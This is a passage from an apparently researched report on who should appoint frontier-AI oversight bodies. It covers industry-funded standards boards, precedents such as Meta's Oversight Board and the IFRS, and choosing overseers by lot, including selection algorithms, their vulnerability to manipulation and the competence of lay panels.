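- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI

The working group had not yet contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

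The list is politically mixed, which would make the Authority harder to dismiss as one party's project. The people on it vary much less in their ties to the companies. Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at the US AI Safety Institute, is probably as well qualified as anyone. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Someone with his record could help set standards for two companies he has helped to govern, while advising the government centre that already tests some frontier models. None of this suggests he would be lenient, but a rule against all past ties would exclude him.

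### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, also had to decide how to appoint the first members when it created its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The company chose four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other initial members. It announced the first 20 members in May 2020. Under the board's charter, a committee of existing members searches for candidates to fill later vacancies. Meta and the public may suggest names, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint the new members.

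The Oversight Board's trust also pays the members. Facebook irrevocably committed $130 million to it at the start, so the company could not cut off salaries after a decision it disliked. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions on cases.

The members were willing to rule against the company. In January 2021 they published their first five rulings, four of which overturned Facebook's decisions. The board picks its own cases and tends to pick hard ones, so this is not an estimate of how often the company was wrong. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on general policy.

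The board is more vulnerable through its funding and remit than through its selection procedure. A gift that cannot be revoked protects the board only until the money runs out, and in 2022 Meta had to promise another $150 million. Meta also decides what the board may review, and a company with that power can leave its board independent and still make its most important decisions without it. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without putting the changes to the board first, and the members could only criticise them afterwards.

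### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic uses a trust to choose company directors. The company picked the first five trustees in 2023, and the sitting trustees choose their successors. The trustees are meant to look after the public benefit and have no financial stake in the company's success.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public sets out the trust's powers, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not hold Anthropic stock directly. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

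The power to elect most of the directors is greater than any power Meta gave its Oversight Board, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But it is indirect, since the trustees do not review models or decide on releases, and the directors they elect have to consider shareholders as well as the public. The first two directors the trust chose were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both have run large technology companies, which is useful experience for a director, but people with that background are probably not the most sceptical of the industry.

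The power to amend an oversight body's rules matters more than any single appointment to it. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust included a failsafe under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Such a clause is reasonable because trustees who choose their own successors could stray far from the trust's purpose, and nobody could vote them out. But trustees who know that shareholders can rewrite their powers may avoid the confrontations the trust was created for.

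### Accounting standards and the Monitoring Board

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies in most of the world use. Companies and accounting firms have paid for much of its work, and they have strong views on how profits should be counted. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, puts two layers between these funders and the people who write the standards.

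1. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the European Commission, the SEC and Japan's Financial Services Agency, takes part in the search for the foundation's trustees and must approve each appointment.
2. The trustees raise the money and appoint the members of the IASB.
3. The IASB's members write the standards, and the trustees may not interfere with the technical content.

The foundation's constitution sets out how trustees are approved and their power to appoint. It also requires full-time IASB members to cut ties with their previous employers, and they can't keep any right to return to their old jobs. A member with no right to return to an accounting firm has less reason to please it, but could still hope for a new job there.

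Public authorities approve the trustees but do not choose the standard-setters, so a government that wants a particular accounting rule has to work through the trustees and then the standard-setters. Governments can still apply pressure in other ways. In October 2008, with European banks in trouble, the European Commission threatened to change the rules for Europe on its own unless the IASB let banks reclassify assets that had fallen in value. The IASB agreed within days, without its usual public consultation. The foundation set up the Monitoring Board the following year, partly to give governments a more regular channel, but no appointment procedure would remove that kind of threat.

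| | First members | Later members | What remains outside the members' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Company chose the co-chairs, then chose the rest with them | Members propose, trustees appoint | Which decisions reach the board, and whether Meta adds money |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company | Sitting trustees | Amendments to the trust, and most shareholder votes |
| IASB | Trustees | Trustees whom public authorities have approved | Whether governments adopt the standards |

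The accounting arrangement is the best of these for frontier AI, because it is the only one in which someone other than the funders or the sitting members must approve the people who make the appointments. Involving several governments would also help with the problem that *Slaughter* created, since a US president could pressure an American agency on such a monitoring board but would have less hold over the British or Japanese one. However, the companies would have to accept foreign officials in the process, and so would the US government, which voted against the UN's scientific panel.

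### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI seemed to have a board that its funders did not control. A non-profit governed the company. Three of the six directors on the non-profit's board did not work at OpenAI, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

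Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

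The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. They lost because the company could not function without its staff and Microsoft's computing power. They also gave almost no public explanation, which made it hard for outsiders to support them. People who think Altman should have stayed can fairly say that staff corrected a bad decision. Even so, the board could not enforce its decision, and better selection of directors would not have changed that.

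The Standards Authority would depend on its members in a similar way. If it refused to approve a model and the developer left, it would lose both the developer's fees and access to its models. Smaller powers may therefore be more useful to it than large ones. A right to publish test results is easier to use than a right to block a release, because publishing results once does not put the whole arrangement at risk.

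### How much power a private body can hold

A voluntary body raises few constitutional problems, since companies join by agreement and it exercises no government power. For the same reason, it can't bind a company that doesn't join. Congress could solve this by requiring all frontier developers to follow the body's standards, as it requires brokers to follow FINRA's, but there is a limit on what private bodies may do with the force of law.

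In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a similar scheme in which the industry proposed prices and a public commission decided. Courts still apply that distinction. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion puts a firm out of business.

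An AI authority with legal force would therefore need a government agency above it that could reject its standards and review its penalties. After *Slaughter*, that agency would very likely answer to the president. Congress would have to choose between keeping a private body independent of the White House and giving it the power to compel companies. A body with that power would still be somewhat better protected than an ordinary agency, because the president would have to overrule it in public and could not simply replace its members. But a president who preferred inaction could tell the agency not to act on any of the body's proposals.

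Competition law sets another limit, and one of its leading cases shows how a private standards body can be captured. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit for electrical wiring asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve the product in its model code. One of the association's technical panels backed the proposal, but anyone who paid to join could vote on it at the annual meeting. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join and sent them to the meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed the plastic company's competition claim to stand.

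### The case for company-funded boards, and the replies

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control could not provide. A body funded by the companies also has strong practical advantages. The companies have the money to pay salaries that keep good evaluators from leaving, and the body could start within months, while Congress has passed nothing and the White House has preferred to leave the industry to itself. Founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed that approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*.

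The US nuclear industry offers a precedent for self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares them in front of the other operators' chief executives. Each operator knew that another company's accident could shut down its own plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it worked fairly well, largely because managers who ignored it would have to deal with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Standards Authority, as now planned, would have no such regulator behind it.

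Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that government should have the final say over mandatory standards because "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It adds that developers have retreated from their own safety commitments over the past year. Stan reports that Nick Clegg, who ran policy at Meta when it created the Oversight Board, has also criticised self-policing by AI companies.

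Other critics fear that the Authority would be too strict, at least with outsiders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he objected to who writes the guardrails and who gets to take part, not to guardrails themselves. Stigler had the same worry about industries that use rules to keep out rivals. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments, which spares those companies the cost for now. But the Authority would also define which models need assessment, so companies without a seat could later have to meet standards that their competitors wrote.

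Both complaints have much the same remedy, which is to take the appointments away from the three founding companies before the first board exists. The companies could ask several public authorities to approve a small group of trustees, who would then choose the board. Large and small developers could elect a minority of its members, as brokers do at FINRA. Former company staff could serve, but the seats for public members should go to people who have not worked for a frontier developer in, say, the past five years, even if fewer of them are engineers as a result. The companies would also need to commit money and model access for several years in advance, as Nguyen and colleagues propose.

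## Choosing overseers by lot: how the draw works and what it prevents

Every arrangement described so far leaves somebody to pick the members, whether an official with a shortlist, a president or the trustees of a company-funded board. Sortition, which means choosing people for a public task by lot, removes that role. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg recommends it as a defence against capture, but for a much smaller job than most advocates of lotteries envisage. He wants citizens chosen by lot to check particular official decisions for signs of capture, not to write laws.

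### What a lottery takes away

An appointer who can choose people for good reasons, such as knowledge or honesty, can also choose them for bad ones, such as a donor's wishes. Bagg takes this point from Peter Stone, a philosopher of lotteries. Only a random draw excludes every bad reason, and it does so by excluding all reasons, including the good ones. A lottery therefore makes sense where excluding bad reasons matters more than keeping good ones.

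Bagg expects three benefits. First, companies can't lobby a lottery the way they can lobby whoever appoints members. Second, people who serve once and briefly have no career in the field for a company or party to advance, so the revolving door has little influence on them. Third, ordinary residents don't share the habits and blind spots of a political class, which makes cultural capture less likely. Only the first benefit comes from the draw itself. The other two depend on who is in the pool and how long they serve, so a lottery that gave former AI engineers five-year terms would lose most of both.

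Bagg thinks it would backfire to fill one or both chambers of a legislature with citizens chosen by lot, as many advocates of sortition propose, because legislators have to weigh every issue against the others, which takes years to learn. Members who served long terms would become career politicians with factions and favours to trade. If terms were short, they would depend on the staff who train them and set their agenda, and companies would then try to capture the staff. Giving each citizen body a single subject doesn't solve this, since somebody still has to divide up the subjects and decide which come first. An oversight task, however, can be small enough for people to learn in days, and they can learn it from openly partisan advocates rather than trainers who claim to be neutral.

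### The draw in Athens

Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, including the 500 seats on the council that prepared business for the citizens' assembly. The pool excluded women, slaves and foreigners. The historian Oliver Dowlen, whose work Bagg draws on, thinks the Athenians adopted the lottery mainly to stop anyone from using public office to promote his own followers.

Athenians combined the lot with checks on officials before and after their terms. Before taking office, a man had to answer questions in public about his citizenship, taxes, military service and treatment of his parents, and any citizen could accuse him. This examination tested eligibility and character but not skill, and Athens elected its generals rather than drawing them by lot. When a man left office, auditors, also drawn by lot, examined his accounts, and he could face trial over what they found. In the fourth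 century BC, Athens also allotted jurors to courts on the morning of a trial, so that nobody could know in advance whom to bribe.

### Bagg's oversight jury

Bagg's citizen oversight jury works much like a trial jury, but it judges an official decision instead of a defendant:

1. A case begins when an outside group with legal standing appeals against a decision. It can also begin automatically when a decision passes a set threshold, such as the approval of a merger above a certain value.
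2. Organisers draw jurors at random from the whole population. Service is compulsory, so the jury does not consist only of people who were keen to take part, and it lasts a few weeks at most.
3. The jurors get one yes-or-no question, which is whether the challengers have shown that officials favoured a private interest at the public's expense. The legislature defines the public interest and the standard of proof in advance.
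4. Advocates for each side present the evidence and argue over it.
5. If the jurors find capture, they either overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

The standard of proof can vary. For a defence contract, Bagg suggests that challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning company manipulated officials. For a large merger, they might only have to show harm to the public, without proving that anyone intended it. The second standard would suit AI better, because capture can happen without anyone planning it.

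In the EU, such a jury could review every AI Office decision to close a qualified alert (the scientific panel's formal warning about a model). The review should be automatic, because outsiders can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

Bagg answers several objections. One is that a legislature could design the jury to suit its friends, which he says is true of any oversight body. He also thinks critics exaggerate how badly jurors handle expert evidence, a question discussed in the next section. He takes most seriously the objection that another body with veto power will obstruct reform, so he wants to proceed cautiously, by experiment.

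For AI, this last objection matters most if companies can bring cases too. A company with good lawyers could challenge every strict decision and delay each one by weeks. One solution would be to let juries review only decisions in a company's favour, such as closed alerts and waived tests. That would be lopsided, but companies can already challenge strict decisions in court.

US law also favours a temporary jury over a standing board. The Constitution specifies who may appoint people to continuing federal offices with significant power, and it does not provide for a lottery. A permanent federal board drawn by lot therefore probably could not enforce the law, for much the same reason that congressional leaders could not choose members of the Federal Election Commission. Jurors probably serve too briefly to count as officers under this rule.

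### How organisers draw a citizens' assembly

Most modern experience of sortition comes from citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Taking part is voluntary, unlike jury service, so the draw is much more complicated.

Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Typically only 2 to 5 percent agree to take part, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). These volunteers form the pool, but they are not typical of the population, partly because graduates, for example, are more likely to say yes. To correct for this, organisers ask volunteers about traits such as age, education and sometimes opinions, and set quotas for each. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. The final lottery must produce a panel that meets every quota.

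Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a 100-member assembly on climate change in a place where 18 percent of people are not very concerned about it. If only 5 percent of the volunteers are unconcerned, a plain lottery would seat about five of them, but the quota might require 16 to 20. To meet the quota, the lottery must give unconcerned volunteers better odds than the rest.

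Random invitations make it hard for an interest group to fill the pool of volunteers with its supporters. The steel conduit makers who recruited 230 people to vote at a fire-safety meeting could not have done the same to a citizens' assembly, because only people who receive an invitation can volunteer. A lottery among people who answered an open call would lack this protection, since a company could urge its supporters to apply.

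Organisers can still let personal choice back in at other stages. In 2017 and 2018, a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly found seven members through personal connections instead of following the procedure, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations then asked whether the assembly was biased. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so organisers have to choose a limited number of municipalities to draw from. Gölz, Maly and colleagues developed ways to make that choice while still giving every resident an equal chance, in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*.

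Last-minute dropouts create another opening for capture, because an organiser who replaces them by hand is again choosing members. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) look for panels that are likely to keep the right size and balance after some members leave.

### How LEXIMIN sets the odds

Older selection software picked members one at a time and avoided people whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of getting a seat. Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to fix this. It finds the lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on.

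A panel with two seats shows the difference. Suppose the quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person who is worried about AI and one who is not. Five people volunteer:

| Volunteer | Graduate | Worried about AI | Chance if picked one at a time | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | 60% | 67% |
| Beth | Yes | Yes | 40% | 33% |
| Carl | No | Yes | 30% | 33% |
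| Dan | No | Yes | 30% | 33% |
| Ed | No | No | 40% | 33% |

Only three panels meet the quotas: Ann with Carl, Ann with Dan, and Beth with Ed. Software that picks one person at a time draws the first member at random, then adds someone who completes a valid panel. Carl has a 30 percent chance of being selected this way, 20 percent from being drawn first and 10 percent from being picked over Dan after Ann is drawn first. LEXIMIN gives each of the three panels an equal chance, which raises the lowest chance any person has from 30 to 33 percent. No lottery can raise it further, because every valid panel contains exactly one of Beth, Carl and Dan, so their chances always add up to 100 percent.

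A real pool of volunteers can form far too many panels to list. The number of ways to choose 100 people from a pool of 1,000 has 140 digits. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then keeps adding whichever panel would improve the lottery most, and stops when no panel would improve it.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a widely used older program, on data from ten real assemblies of 20 to 170 members. In nine of the ten, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 percent. The lowest chance for any volunteer in that pool was at most 0.03 percent under LEGACY, but 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN. LEGACY gave the lowest chances to people with several overrepresented traits, and would probably have done so in any pool for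 the same assembly.

Organisers can also hold the last step of the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits. Volunteers could check their odds by counting the panels that included them. This makes it very hard to swap members once the list is out, but organisers could still tilt the result earlier by choosing which traits get quotas.

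### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers report their own traits, including opinions that organisers cannot check. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-seat climate panel with eight seats for people who are more concerned about the climate and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of a seat, or about 8 percent. One who claims to be less concerned competes with the other four for two seats and has a 40 percent chance. If that volunteer is drawn, the more concerned side also gains a ninth seat.

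No selection method can remove this temptation completely while the pool is skewed, but LEXIMIN can make it much worse. Suppose the pool for the two-seat AI panel is Ed, two worried graduates named Beth and Fay, and nine worried non-graduates like Carl. None of the nine can serve, because each would need an unworried graduate as a partner and the pool has none. Ed is certain of one seat, and Beth and Fay each have a 50 percent chance of the other.

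Now Fay claims she isn't worried. She becomes the only possible partner for all nine, so there are ten valid panels and she is on nine of them. To make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, LEXIMIN gives each panel a 10 percent chance, so Fay's chance rises to 90 percent. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single lie can raise a volunteer's chance of selection from zero to 100 percent, however large the pool is.

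A company could exploit this without understanding the algorithm. In tests on real pools, a liar could do very well under LEXIMIN just by claiming the most underrepresented answer to every question. A company could tell any supporters who had received an invitation to do this. The tests show what a liar could gain, but they don't measure how many volunteers lie.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues suggest inviting more people, dropping quotas on traits that strongly affect who volunteers, and using an algorithm that penalises very high chances of selection. Larger pools did little to protect LEXIMIN but helped a lot with algorithms that penalise high chances. However, the tested versions of those algorithms gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection in each of the eight datasets.

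Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tried to limit both extremes with an algorithm called Goldilocks. It looks for the lottery with the lowest value of

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

where γ sets how much the lowest chance matters, and is usually 1. In the two-seat example, Goldilocks would give Fay a 50 percent chance after her lie, exactly what she had when she told the truth. The cost falls on the nine people like Carl, who would each get about 6 percent instead of 10. On real data, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chance in seven of nine assemblies.

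The newest method makes every valid panel equally likely. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes it as drawing a panel at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until one passes. The paper's algorithm, MaxEntropy, gets the same result faster, and it worked on 78 of 86 real draws. The paper proves that the method limits the gains from lying as well as any method can, provided that the pool has plenty of the kinds of people the quotas call for. (The two-seat pool does not, and Fay would still get 90 percent.) Organisers have nothing to adjust once they have set the quotas. But volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN. Across 47 draws, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4 percent, compared with 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN.

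If companies have reason to pack an AI oversight body, it should probably accept somewhat less equal chances of selection in return for less manipulation, and set quotas only for traits that organisers can check. It might then end up with too many people who already had strong views on AI. Bagg's compulsory jury largely avoids this tradeoff. Because nobody volunteers, organisers don't need quotas to correct for who does, and lying about a trait doesn't help anyone get a seat, although some people will lie to get out of serving.

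### What a lottery cannot do about the pool

Suppose that a share p of the pool is compromised, meaning that these people would side with a company whatever the evidence, and that organisers draw n members from it. The chance that compromised members form a majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For a body of 15, this means adding the chances of drawing exactly 8 compromised members, exactly 9, and so on up to 15.

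| Compromised share of the pool | Compromised majority among 15 members | Compromised majority among 45 members |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% | 91% |

A lottery protects strongly against capture when most of the pool is honest. If 30 percent of the pool is compromised, an appointer who wanted to capture a 15-member body could do it by choosing eight compromised people, while a lottery would produce a captured body only about once in 20 draws. If most of the pool is compromised, a lottery usually produces a captured body, and adding members makes this more likely, whereas an honest appointer could still search the pool for 15 good people.

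A lottery protects the choice of members but doesn't remove compromised people from the pool. On most AI questions, probably few ordinary residents are compromised. Among people who have trained frontier models, the share could be well over half, though nobody has measured it, and a past job does not make someone compromised. Organisers could screen the pool first and draw only from vetted experts, but then whoever does the screening becomes a target for capture.

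A two-thirds voting rule makes a body chosen by lot much easier to paralyse than a simple majority rule does. If a body of 15 needs ten votes to act, six compromised members can block it, while under majority rule it takes eight. When 30 percent of the pool is compromised, the chance of drawing at least six compromised members is about 28 percent, compared with about 5 percent for at least eight.

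The formula assumes that the draws are independent, so that picking one compromised member doesn't change the odds for the next seat. This is nearly true when the pool is large. In a small pool, each compromised person drawn leaves fewer behind, which helps slightly if most of the pool is honest. With 15 compromised people in a pool of 50, the chance of a compromised majority on a body of 15 is about 2 percent, rather than the 5 percent the formula gives.

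The selection algorithm can violate the assumption in a more dangerous way. LEXIMIN and Goldilocks choose among relatively few panels, and de Azevedo and Gölz warn that this can strongly link some volunteers' chances of selection. In an extreme case, a lottery could put all 15 compromised people from the pool of 50 on a single panel, give that panel a 30 percent chance, and spread the other 70 percent evenly over panels drawn from the remaining 35 people. Every volunteer would then have a 30 percent chance of selection, so the lottery would look fair, but the risk of a captured body would be 30 percent instead of 2 percent. Nothing suggests that a real draw has come close to this. Still, organisers should check which people keep appearing together, as well as each person's odds. MaxEntropy avoids most of the problem because it doesn't restrict the draw to a short list of panels.

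### Pressure after the draw

The formula also assumes that each person is either compromised or honest before the draw and stays that way. Until the draw, a company can't know whom to approach, and bribing everyone in a large pool would be expensive and hard to hide. Once the names are known, it can concentrate on a few people. If 30 percent of the pool is compromised, a body of 15 starts with four or five compromised members on average, so the company needs to win over only three or four more for a majority.

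Bagg accepts that private interests could try to bribe or threaten jurors, but thinks these crude methods are easier to police than the hint of a future job. Courts already protect jurors by keeping them anonymous, limiting press coverage and monitoring them after the trial. A company also has little time to influence a jury that sits for two weeks.

These protections suit a standing AI oversight body poorly. Its members would visit companies and meet their staff for months or years, so they could not stay anonymous. A company could offer them speaking fees, research grants or jobs, much as it could overseers chosen any other way. Anonymity also conflicts with publishing members' declarations of interests. A short-lived jury can keep its members' names secret until the verdict and then publish them with their declarations, but a permanent board has to choose between anonymity and disclosure.

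Governments can also apply pressure after the draw. If a minister can dismiss members or cut the body's budget, the lottery protects the body only until it issues a report the minister dislikes. The staff who brief the members are another target. Bagg warns that people who cannot influence the draw can still shape the outcome through the information and training members receive, and that this danger grows with the amount of training the task requires. Members would need much more training to judge whether a frontier model is safe than to decide whether an agency had a good reason to skip a test it normally runs.

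### AI ethics boards chosen by lot

Some companies and public bodies have set up boards to advise them on AI ethics, and they usually choose the members themselves. Google cancelled one such board in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when employees protested against one of the members it had chosen. Critics suspect that many of these boards exist mainly to improve the image of the organisations that set them up.

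*The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (Conti and Seele, 2023) proposes choosing board members through "qualified informed lotteries". The two-step model combines selection by lot with the kind of deliberation used in citizens' assemblies, and involves the people the technology affects. Conti and Seele object that earlier remedies were top-down and relied on experts. They argue that their model would reduce the industry's influence, make it harder to use a board as a façade, and give the public more reason to trust it. They recommend it to public and private organisations.

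A lottery would stop a company from filling its ethics board with friends, and Google could not have been blamed for favouring a member chosen by lot. But the company could still decide who was eligible, what the board saw and whether to follow its advice. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar weakness, because Meta decides what the board may review. For a lottery to constrain a company in practice, the company would have to let an outside body define the pool and run the draw, and let the members choose which of the company's decisions to examine.

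## Whether citizens chosen by lot can judge technical questions

A lottery can stop companies and governments from choosing an oversight body's members, but most of the people it picks will know little about AI. To judge a frontier model, they would have to learn unfamiliar facts, decide which experts to believe when they disagree, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers have observed lay groups doing each of these things, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

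### How much people learn in a few days

Deliberative polls measure learning most directly. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants briefing papers, alternate small-group discussion with questions to experts, and then repeat the survey. The first national poll of this kind brought 301 people to Manchester for a weekend in 1994 to discuss crime. James Fishkin, who devised the method, and Robert Luskin wrote in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005) that the share of factual questions participants answer correctly usually rises, often by around ten percentage points.

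A control group shows whether people would have changed anyway. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a 2023 poll of more than 700 Californians, used two control groups, only one of which saw the video briefing. This lets researchers separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. But the factual questions in these polls mostly cover material from the briefing, so a higher score shows that people absorbed what the organisers told them, but not whether they would notice a mistake in it.

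The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review gave citizens a harder task. About 24 voters, chosen by lot with quotas, spent up to five days on one proposed law, questioned its supporters and opponents, and wrote a one-page statement that the state printed in its voters' pamphlet. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues observed the sessions and surveyed the panellists and the wider public. In 2010, 21 of 24 panellists opposed a measure for longer mandatory prison sentences. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the statement supported the measure, compared with about 40 percent of those who had read it. Those who had read it also knew more about the measure. The measure still passed, partly because many voters never saw the statement.

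The Oregon panels show that two dozen strangers can produce an accurate summary of a disputed ballot measure within a week. Each measure had organised supporters and opponents who knew the subject and wanted to expose the other side's errors. An AI panel might lack this advantage, because almost everyone who knows an unreleased model well may work for its developer.

Ireland's assemblies are better known but are weaker evidence of technical competence. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members chosen by lot and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 percent of the members who voted favoured allowing it for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. An earlier convention, in which one-third of the members were politicians, had backed same-sex marriage with 79 percent in favour,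 and 62 percent of voters agreed in 2015. But in March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

Researchers assessed the Irish assemblies mainly through observation and questionnaires, and members generally reported that they had learned a lot and could speak freely. Agreement with a referendum shows that an assembly was in touch with the public, which is close to what one wants from it on a moral question. But a public vote couldn't confirm an assembly's finding that an AI model is safe.

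### What happened to France's 149 proposals

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had a more technical brief. Its 150 members met for seven sessions in 2019 and 2020 to find socially just ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that they produced 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without a filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct implementation.

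People still disagree about how many proposals the government adopted. In June 2020 Macron promised to adopt 146 of the 149, and ministers later described most of them as at least partly under way. In March 2021 Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted about 10 percent as taken up unchanged, a little over a third as weakened and about half as rejected. Reporterre's 10 percent is the relevant figure if "without a filter" is read strictly, and Ter-Minassian agrees that the government did not implement most proposals in their original form. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

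A government can reject good proposals because they cost money or annoy an industry, so a low adoption rate does not show that the members were incompetent. But an assembly can do little when the body it advises loses interest, as the low rate shows. Requiring the regulator to answer each of an AI assembly's recommendations in writing would at least make the rejections visible.

### How juries compare with judges and doctors

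Trial juries provide the longest record of laypeople making binding decisions on contested evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed 78 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel did not find more disagreement in cases with difficult evidence, though there should have been more if juries struggled with it. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) partly replicated the study with more than 300 newer trials in four places. They found a similar rate of agreement and no sign that complicated evidence lowered it.

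The rate at which a judge and jury agree does not show how often they are right. If they disagree in 22 percent of cases, one of them must be wrong in each, so their average error rate is at least 11 percent. It is higher if they sometimes agree on the wrong verdict, which could happen because most judges are not scientists either and may misunderstand an expert in the same way as jurors.

Medical negligence trials offer a closer comparison, because researchers can ask independent doctors to review the same cases. *Doctors & Juries* (2007), by Philip Peters, brings together studies that did this. Doctors won 80 to 90 percent of trials when the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70 percent when it was borderline, and about half when it was strong. Jurors responded to the quality of the evidence, but they also let off many doctors whom other doctors would have faulted. Peters attributes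 this partly to the defendants' greater resources and social standing, and to jurors' willingness to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Frontier AI companies have money, prestige and the best-informed witnesses, and several of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named deference to status as a channel of influence. A jury could give a developer the benefit of the doubt too often even if nobody had bribed it.

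### What citizens have decided about AI

So far, assemblies and polls on AI have only advised. The most recent ones come first in this table:

| When | Participants | Organiser or sponsor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | About 150 EU residents, chosen by lot | European Commission | Democracy, including AI and social media |
| May to October 2026 | More than 2,700 Californians, open to all | State of California | AI, work and the economy |
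| November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Stanford and six companies | AI agents |
| October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado | Stanford | Colorado's AI law |
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta and Stanford | AI chatbots |

The European panel met for three sessions and delivered 23 recommendations in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). The panel covered many subjects besides AI, including media literacy and crisis preparedness, so members could hardly have examined any AI system in detail.

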